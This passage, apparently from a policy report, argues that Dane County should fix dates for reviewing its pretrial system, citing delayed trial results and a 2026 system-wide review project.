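The county should also set a fixed date for review, because people with the power to act may not notice these events. Experiments alone are too slow. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the council heard the results of its trial in January 2024, four years after the last case entered it and well after the county had begun to replace the matrix that the trial had tested. WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project* reports that the county was chosen in 2026 for a 12-month review of its whole system, from first contact with the police to the end of a case.
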